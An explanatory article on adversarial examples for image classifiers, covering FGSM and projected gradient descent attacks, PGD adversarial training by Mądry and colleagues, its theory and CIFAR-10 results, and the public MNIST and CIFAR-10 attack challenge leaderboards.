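# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent and the shared models used to compare defences

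## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. Its best-known form uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in many small steps for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. The model then trains on the altered images. Researchers also publish models trained this way so that others can attack the same model or compare a new defence with it. Measuring how well a model resists these attacks is harder than explaining what the attacks do to it.

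### Turning the gradient on the image

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a probability for every class. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a network that gives the correct class 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

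The same calculation, known as backpropagation, also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. This gradient has one entry per colour value, and a positive entry means that slightly increasing that value raises the loss. Anyone who can compute the gradient therefore knows whether to increase or decrease each value to make the classifier do worse.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients of this kind in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013) to attack classifiers that separate two classes by the sign of a score. Their procedure lowered the score step by step, and whenever a step went beyond a fixed maximum distance from the original input, it moved the point back to the edge of the permitted region. In a small demonstration, they made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, although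 the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. Their more realistic target was a detector of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep neural networks have the same weakness, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Changes that a viewer could hardly see made AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

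Two of their comparisons on handwritten digits ruled out general sensitivity to noise and a quirk of one training run as explanations for the weakness. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial examples also carried over to other networks. Those built on a linear classifier caused a 35.9% error rate on a separately trained network with two hidden layers, while random noise of about the same average size caused no errors.

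*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the definition that most later work uses. It calls x′ an adversarial example for an image x if x′ is close to x under some distance measure and the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label of x.

### What the attacker may change

Researchers in this field often use three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, each 32 by 32 pixels with 3,072 colour values in total. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and researchers normally use a version with 1,000 classes. The undefended networks that Athalye and colleagues used as reference points correctly classified 99.3% of test images in MNIST, 95% in CIFAR-10 and 78.0% in ImageNet, so MNIST is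 the easiest of the three and ImageNet the hardest.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the allowed changes to the input. They argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for a particular one, which is harder to achieve. For images, the allowed changes are usually defined by a numerical limit on a norm of the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original.

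The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The attacker must keep the chosen norm at or below a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker change each value by at most 8 on the original scale. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once. An l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can distribute across the values in any way. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one value by about 127 on the original scale and leave the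 rest alone, or change every value by a little over 2.

Real attackers do not keep to norm budgets. Someone who wants to fool a camera can rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets make a highly limited threat model, but they defend it as a minimum because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

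### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs nothing more complicated than a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the score changes by w·η. Under an l-infinity budget the attacker can choose each entry of η separately, anywhere between −ε and +ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

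η = ε · sign(w)

Each input then shifts the score by ε times the size of its weight, and all the shifts are in the same direction. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is ε·m·n.

In a linear model with 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and weights of size 0.01, the worst perturbation within a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.02, even though every pixel moves just as far. If a score above zero means "cat", an image with a score of 0.5 keeps that label under a typical random change but loses it under the worst perturbation. The gap widens with the size of the image. Four times as many inputs, with weights of the same size, would quadruple the worst shift but only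 double the typical random one.

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss behaves roughly as if it were. Write J for the loss. Near an image x with label y,

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the image. That gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

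This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step of full size and requires one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.25. This is far above 8/255, but a person can still read the altered digits because the originals are nearly pure black and white. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. They also trained the same kind of network on digits with random changes of plus or minus 0.25 per pixel, and this network still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples. That fits the arithmetic above, since random changes hardly ever resemble the worst one.

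Researchers dispute how far the linear account holds for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in a direct test, the networks were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and an image and its FGSM version did not lie in the same linear region. That counts against the strict claim that networks fail because they are too linear. The sum over many small contributions still roughly explains why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable, but a single long step along the first gradient may end far from the worst point. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by FGSM alone.

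### A measurement with one reliable side

Researchers usually report two figures for a defended network. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Neither is much use without the other. For example, no attack can change the output of a ten-class classifier that labels every image "cat", but its clean accuracy is only about 10%.

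Ideally, a measure of robustness would give the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. Testing every change is impossible, because if each colour value can move up to 8 steps up or down, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted variants, a number with almost 3,800 digits. An attack tests a tiny, well-chosen selection of them. Finding a misclassified variant proves that the image is not robust, but finding none does not prove that it is, since the attack may have looked in the wrong place, stopped too early or contained a bug.

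Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack can lower it without any change to the network. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), the bounds from PGD and a newer attack differed by over 22% on one adversarially trained MNIST network. Running several different attacks can tighten the bound, if an image counts as robust only when all of them fail on it.

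Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certification method proves mathematically that no variant of a given image within the budget fools the model, and the share of images with such a proof is the lower bound. True robust accuracy lies between this and the upper bound that attacks provide. In a 2019 review of the state of the art, Carlini and colleagues considered proof preferable in principle but found it computationally demanding, and often infeasible for networks of even modest size unless they were designed for it. The robustness that anyone could prove was also often orders of magnitude below what attacks suggested for the best unproven defences. A proof also covers only the images checked.

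### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the weights but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on one model and reuses them against another, so it needs no gradients from the target.

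Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, combined the last two. They had Amazon's and Google's online services train digit classifiers, and used only the labels the classifiers returned. They used 800 queries to train a substitute model, ran FGSM on it with a budget of 0.3, and sent the resulting images to the hosted models. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

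Such attacks showed that a defence can look better than it is. Papernot and colleagues used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, so that the attacker's search stalls even though adversarial examples still exist. One of their cases was defensive distillation, a training procedure that they hypothesised flattens the gradients around the training images. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on a distilled network but succeeded when they ran it on an ordinary substitute and transferred the results to the distilled network. Biggio and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2013. Their neural networks seemed much more robust than their other PDF detectors because the networks' score was almost flat over large regions, which stopped gradient descent after a few steps. Once they added a second term that drew the search towards typical harmless files,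 the search could continue.

Comparing white-box and transferred attacks can reveal masking. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack should cause at least as many errors as a transferred one. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured both on ImageNet, using a one-step attack with a budget of 16/256. As expected, an ordinary network made more errors on examples built from its own gradients (69.6%) than on examples from a different network (43.8%). After adversarial training with one-step attacks, a version of the same network made fewer errors on examples built from its own gradients (26.6%) than on those from the other network (36.3%). Reporting only the white-box figure would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

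For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and to test the defence with attacks designed specifically for it, known as adaptive attacks.

### Why published figures resist comparison

Suppose one team reports 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and another reports 50%, both at 8/255. If the first team used a weak attack and the second a strong one, the figures do not show which network is more robust. Both are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and the first might drop to 20% under the second team's attack. Differences in network size also confound the comparison, because a larger network may score higher whatever the defence. If the budgets or datasets differ, the teams have measured different things.

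Defences were normally tested under different conditions. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Six were tested on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST, some with l-infinity budgets and some with l2, and only five of the nine shared both a dataset and a budget. Implementations of the same attack can also differ. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attack implementations under equal conditions and scored each by how close it came to the combined best result of all 102 on the same model. One refined version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attributed such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

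The most direct remedy is to let other people attack the network behind a claim. Carlini and colleagues urge authors to release their trained model along with their code, because the researchers in the study of the nine defences spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

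## The 2017 CIFAR-10 network trained against projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the most damaging images that a multi-step gradient search could find. They also released networks trained this way for others to attack in a public challenge. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM examples, and other researchers had turned FGSM into a multi-step attack. Mądry and colleagues combined the two in one mathematical objective and tested whether the attack was reliable enough to train against.

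### Training on the worst permitted image

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

L is the loss, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. This objective includes no altered images, so a network can reach a very low average loss even if every image has a misclassified neighbour a few pixel steps away. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues therefore consider the weakness of ordinary networks unsurprising (*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, 2018).

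The 2017 method replaces the loss at each image with the loss at its worst permitted variant:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations δ. In the CIFAR-10 experiments it contains every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 8. The inner maximisation is the problem a white-box attacker tries to solve, which is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is the problem of adjusting the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Min-max problems of this type go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

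A worst-case negative-logarithm loss below 0.69 guarantees that no permitted change can cause an error, because the correct class gets more than half of the probability at every permitted variant. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, which an attack may miss. Training may therefore reduce the loss at the points the attack finds while the loss stays high elsewhere.

FGSM is a crude way to solve the inner problem of this objective, because it treats the loss as linear across the whole permitted region.

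### Many small steps instead of one

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

In this formula, x_t is the altered image after t steps, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Under an l-infinity budget, the permitted set is a box around the original image, and the projection clips each colour value separately, so anything above x + ε becomes x + ε and anything below x − ε becomes x − ε. The word "descent" is slightly misleading, because the attack increases the loss by descending on its negative.

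Mądry and colleagues start each run at a random point in the box instead of at the image. A two-pixel image is enough to show what the steps, the clipping and the random start do.

Suppose the pixels have the values 120 and 60, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The first pixel can then range from 112 to 128 and the second from 52 to 68. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that a two-class network has the loss

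L = 0.60 + 0.02a − 0.01b + 0.005ab

At the original image the loss is 0.60, which corresponds to a probability of 55% for the correct class, so the network classifies the image correctly. The gradient is 0.02 + 0.005b for the first pixel and −0.01 + 0.005a for the second, where a and b are the changes to the first and second pixels. At the original image these entries are +0.02 and −0.01, so FGSM raises the first pixel by 8 and lowers the second by 8. This gives (128, 52) and reduces the loss to 0.52, which makes the correct class more probable. The attack fails because the second entry turns positive once the first pixel has risen by more than 2, but FGSM computes the gradient only at the original image.

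PGD does look again. Starting from the random point (125, 57), its first three steps are as follows.

| Step | Gradient | Before clipping | After clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (125, 57) | 0.655 |
| 1 | (+0.005, +0.015) | (127, 59) | (127, 59) | 0.715 |
| 2 | (+0.015, +0.025) | (129, 61) | (128, 61) | 0.790 |
| 3 | (+0.025, +0.030) | (130, 63) | (128, 63) | 0.850 |

After the first step, the loss is above 0.69 and the network already misclassifies the image. The second step would take the first pixel to 129, which is outside the box, so the projection returns it to 128, while the second pixel keeps its full step. Three more steps take the image to the corner (128, 68), where the correct class has a probability of 37% and the loss is 1.00, the maximum for any permitted image.

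A run from (114, 54) ends at the opposite corner, (112, 52), where the loss is 0.84. Both entries of the gradient are negative at the starting point, so the first step reaches that corner, and later steps stay there. The corner is a local maximum because every small permitted move away from it lowers the loss, although the loss is higher at another point. The image at this corner is still an adversarial example, but a slightly less damaging one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of two, and its box could contain a vast number of such local maxima.

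### The training loop and its cost

With the CIFAR-10 settings, and colour values on the scale from 0 to 255, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
for each pass over the training set:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:

        # inner search: the weights θ stay fixed
        x_adv = x + random values between -8 and +8
        repeat 7 times:
            g     = gradient of L(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
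            x_adv = x_adv + 2 * sign(g)
            x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - 8, x + 8)
            x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 255)

        # outer update: an ordinary training step on the altered images
        θ = θ - η * gradient of the average L(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to θ
```

The learning rate η sets the size of the weight update. The altered images replace the originals in every batch. Each update requires a new search for adversarial examples, because the old ones were the worst images for the previous weights. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within one update, since each image gets a new random start each time it is used.

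The search makes training expensive. A forward pass computes the network's output and a backward pass computes a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per update, and FGSM training needs two. Training against 7-step PGD needs eight, seven for the search and one for the weights. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) lists the original settings as 200 passes over the training set in batches of 128 images.<br>

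CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so training with the settings in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* takes about 78,000 weight updates and 625,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. Later researchers tried to reduce this computation by going back to one-step attacks.

### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

The outer update treats the perturbation as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this simplification is valid.

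Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists everywhere and changes continuously, and that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. The theorem then gives

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with δ* held fixed on the right-hand side. A small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss, which makes it a descent direction.

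An example with one weight, θ, and one input value, which the attacker changes by δ, shows why. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −3 and 3. At θ = 2, the loss is highest when δ = 2. If δ stays at 2, the loss is 2θ − 2, which has a slope of 2. If the attacker chooses the δ that maximizes the loss for every θ, the worst-case loss is θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 2 is also 2. The slopes match because a slight shift in δ hardly changes the loss at its maximum, so the attacker's response does not affect the slope.

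Real networks do not meet these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so their gradient jumps at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, causes similar jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a point where the gradient jumps.

They also concede that PGD may stop at a local maximum. They argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller region where that point is the maximum, so the update lowers the loss on that adversarial example. This is a weaker claim, since the loss may rise elsewhere in the box. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a one-layer ReLU network in which a poor inner solution can even stop training, because the gradient at the wrong perturbation is zero.

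The remaining condition, a single worst perturbation, exposed an error in the 2017 paper. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction, provided it is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, gives a counterexample that fits on one line:

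φ(θ) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of θδ = |θ|

At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and the update moves θ to −η. The attacker can then switch to δ = −1, which raises the worst-case loss from zero to η. This happens however small the learning rate η is. The original proof relies on the inference that, because a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, a step in the opposite direction must lower it. When several values of δ tie for the maximum, both directions can raise it.

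Near-ties are common in practice, though exact ties may be uncommon. Cevher reports that PGD runs on the same image from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. A weight update of finite size can then reduce the loss at one of them and increase it at another. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a related difficulty with the same cause: the worst-case loss has a kink wherever the worst perturbation jumps from one place to another, and a larger budget makes the kink sharper and training harder.

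Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several adversarial examples per image and combining their gradients into a better direction for updating the network. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a layer's values across each batch. Standard PGD training did better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

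The existing guarantees need extra assumptions. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves convergence for approximate inner solutions if the loss is smooth enough and, by a linear estimate, could rise only a little further at each solution. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, cover two-layer networks, assuming that the attack uses a modified loss and that a linear boundary can separate the classes. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that if attacker and classifier take turns choosing their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

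The case for the simple update is therefore mostly empirical. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### One hundred thousand random starts

Training against PGD makes sense only if PGD usually finds a point close to the worst one. The inner problem of finding that worst point can have many local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues expected it to be intractable. They tested this on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, running PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image and continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

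For each image and network, the final losses lay in a narrow range without extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the PGD-trained networks. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions from the original image to these end points were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, as the one ending at (112, 52) does in the two-pixel example.

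If almost every run ends at about the same loss, one run is nearly as good as the best of 100,000, and a single random start per update is enough. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much higher maxima than PGD does. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it.

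The experiment cannot rule out rare maxima with a much higher loss, as the paper acknowledges. If PGD can reach a maximum from only one millionth of the box, there is about a 90% chance that all 100,000 random starts will miss it. The restarts also use the same algorithm and loss, so misleading gradients can mislead every run in the same way. The runs could then agree closely and still all miss a much higher loss.

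Something similar happened with the MNIST network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", which was trained with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Under an l2 budget, PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at 4.5, which is large enough to change the digit that a person sees. An attack that used only the network's decisions showed that the network was far less robust. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" suggests that the first layer may have hidden the gradient from PGD, because it had learned to ignore pixels below a certain brightness. This result does not refute the paper's conjecture about first-order attacks, because the successful attack was not a first-order one, but it does undermine the broader expectation that robustness to PGD would cover all the attacks known at the time.

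A high loss also does not guarantee the misclassification an attacker wants. Cevher illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four possible classes. One perturbation gives the dog class a probability of 49% and the cat class 51%, which is an error with a loss of 0.71. Another gives the dog class 26% and each of the others 25% or less. This almost doubles the loss, to 1.35, but the network still classifies the picture correctly. An attack that maximises the loss would select the second perturbation and miss the error. Partly for this reason, researchers also run PGD on the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which directly compares the score of the correct class with the scores of the wrong ones.

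### Results on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used a residual network and a wide version with ten times as many filters in most layers. Residual networks are a standard design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They trained each network separately on unmodified images, on FGSM examples with a budget of 8, and on 7-step PGD examples with the same budget. They measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images.

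| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The main result came from the wide PGD-trained network, which classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, 7.9 percentage points less than the same network after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 3.5% for the ordinarily trained network. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

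The network's measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. It was 56.1% under FGSM, more than 10 points above the 20-step result. The seven-step attack used in training also gave a higher figure than the 20-step attack, by 4.2 points. Seven steps of size 2 can move a pixel by at most 14, slightly less than the full width of the box, while 20 steps are more than enough to cross it and change direction. A 30-step attack on the CW loss gave 46.8%, and other settings for PGD made little difference. AutoAttack, a stronger standard test, later measured 44.04% for the released model, so the 20-step estimate was less than two points too high.

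The network also passed the check for gradient masking that compares white-box attacks with transferred ones. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples built on a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those built on an ordinarily trained network. Both figures are well above its accuracy under white-box attacks, as expected if its gradients are not masked.

The wide FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 90.3% of unmodified images, but it misclassified every image under PGD. Adding a small random change before the FGSM step did not reveal this weakness, since accuracy was still 95.0%, but FGSM examples transferred from an ordinary wide network reduced accuracy to 53.7%.

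Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. A network can learn to recognise these examples without becoming stable in the rest of the box. They add that when the budget is small, the loss is often close to linear across the box, so FGSM and PGD find similar points and FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against.

### Why small networks fail

Robust classification requires a more complicated decision boundary. If the examples of two classes are dots on a sheet of paper, a straight line may separate them. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, each dot becomes a square with sides of length 2ε, and the boundary must not cut through any square. A line that separates the dots may cut through several squares, and avoiding them can take a boundary with many bends, which a small network may be unable to represent.

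Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. They began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer, and repeatedly doubled its size. Even the small networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training, but with PGD training they assigned every image to the same class.

This can happen because of the training objective. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, these constant predictions give a better value of the objective. Larger networks avoided this problem, and their worst-case loss fell as their size increased.

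On CIFAR-10, the simple network was already large enough to learn something under PGD training. Widening it mainly improved accuracy on unmodified images, from 79.4% to 87.3%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Width had a far greater effect on the training images, where the average loss on PGD examples fell from 1.11 to 0.0218. A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class, so the wide network had almost completely solved the min-max problem on its training images, at least as measured by 7-step PGD. On new images, it still misclassified more than half of the examples produced by the 20-step attack.

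## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenge networks that everyone could attack

In the summer of 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited anyone to attack two of their PGD-trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Every attacker on a leaderboard faced the same weights, the same 10,000 test images and the same perturbation limit, so any difference between two results came from the attacks. The organisers hoped that researchers proposing new defences would adopt the format.

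### Secret weights and a published digest

For the first few months, the organisers withheld the weights of the challenge networks but released the training code, the architecture and two practice networks for each dataset, one trained with PGD and one trained ordinarily. The PGD-trained practice network for MNIST differed from the secret one only in its random starting weights. Attackers could use such copies for transfer attacks.

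Attackers submitted a file of altered test images, subject to the same l-infinity budgets used in training (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10). The organisers checked that the images stayed within the budget, ran the secret network on them and emailed back its prediction for every image, so each submission gave the attacker a little information about the network.

The organisers also published a SHA-256 digest of each secret weight file in advance. The digest is a 64-character string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Once the weights were public, anyone could recompute the digest and confirm that the organisers had not swapped in a different network after seeing the attacks.

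The strongest black-box attack on the MNIST network was AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce perturbations. It reduced accuracy to 92.76%. Florian Tramèr had earlier reduced it to 93.54% by running PGD against three separately trained copies at once. PGD against the single public copy was the weakest attack on the leaderboard, leaving accuracy at 97.79%. The two PGD entries may have differed in other settings too, but the gap suggests that perturbations built on one copy relied partly on features specific to that copy.

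On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack again used PGD examples from the public PGD-trained copy, which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. FGSM examples from the ordinarily trained network reduced it to 85.23%. The CIFAR-10 black-box leaderboard listed only the organisers' initial entries.

### From 89.62% to 88.00% on MNIST

The organisers released the MNIST weights in October 2017. In November they opened a white-box leaderboard, which accepted entries until May 2022.

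| Attack on the MNIST network | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nov 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | Nov 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | Nov 2017 | 89.62% |
| Attack on a chosen wrong class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| Interval Attacks | Feb 2019 | 88.42% |
| MultiTargeted | Aug 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | Jan 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | Feb 2020 | 88.13% |
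| Guided Local Attack | Aug 2021 | 88.00% |

In almost four years, new attacks fooled the network on only 162 more images than PGD with 50 restarts had at the start. Almost half of that increase came in the first seven months. Restarting PGD 50 times instead of running it once had already fooled the network on 290 more images. Restarts help most on images where a single run rarely succeeds. If one run has a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example, 50 runs have a 92% chance.

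The board also lists a version of the Distributionally Adversarial Attack with a result of 88.06%, dated 29 February 2019, but 2019 was not a leap year. The correct year is probably 2020, because MultiTargeted took first place in August 2019 with a weaker result.

The CIFAR-10 weights followed in December 2017. The first four results below come from the challenge leaderboard, and the last two come from Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019). *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* compared their attack with the best one known at the time.

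| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Dec 2017 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps, one run | Dec 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | Aug 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Aug 2018 | 44.71% |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack | 2019 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted combined with PGD | 2019 | 44.03% |

Here the decline from a single PGD run was about three percentage points, and 1.8 of them came from adding nine more starting points.

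### What a slow decline supports

These results are good evidence that PGD with restarts had brought accuracy on these networks close to the lowest that later attacks could reach. They fit Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other first-order attacks would do little better than PGD. The evidence is stronger than an evaluation by a defence's own authors, because the attackers had the weights, plenty of time and a reason to find errors.

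But 88.00% is only an upper bound, and an unknown kind of attack could succeed on many of the remaining 8,800 images. The board also doesn't show how hard people tried. The organisers promised to list attacks that beat all earlier ones and said they might list new types of attack, so most failed attempts would not have appeared. A long gap between entries might mean that the network was hard to break or that researchers had lost interest.

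The leaderboard also scored each attack separately, so it could not show how much combining attacks would tighten the bound. Gowal and colleagues tested this with three of their own attacks on the MNIST network. The best one left 88.21% accuracy, and all three together left 88.18%, a difference of three images. All three were versions of PGD, so they probably failed on many of the same images. Combining less similar attacks might have made a larger difference.

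### Comparing attacks on a fixed target

Researchers could use the challenge networks to test whether a new attack idea improved on PGD. MultiTargeted, Square Attack and output-diversified starts each changed a different part of the search for adversarial examples.

#### One wrong class at a time

MultiTargeted changes the loss. An ordinary PGD attack may use the margin loss, which subtracts the score of the correct class from the highest score of any wrong class. The attack then targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if no perturbation within the budget could make the network predict that class.

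Suppose the attacker can choose a single number t between −1 and 1, and there are two wrong classes. Relative to the correct class, the first has a score of −1 + 0.8t and the second has a score of −1 − 1.2t. At t = 1 the first class reaches only −0.2, so the attack fails. At t = −1 the second class reaches +0.2, so the attack succeeds. Ordinary PGD that starts above zero increases the first class's score until it gets stuck at t = 1. One random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and two have a 75% chance. MultiTargeted makes a separate run for each wrong class, so it always finds the error in two runs.

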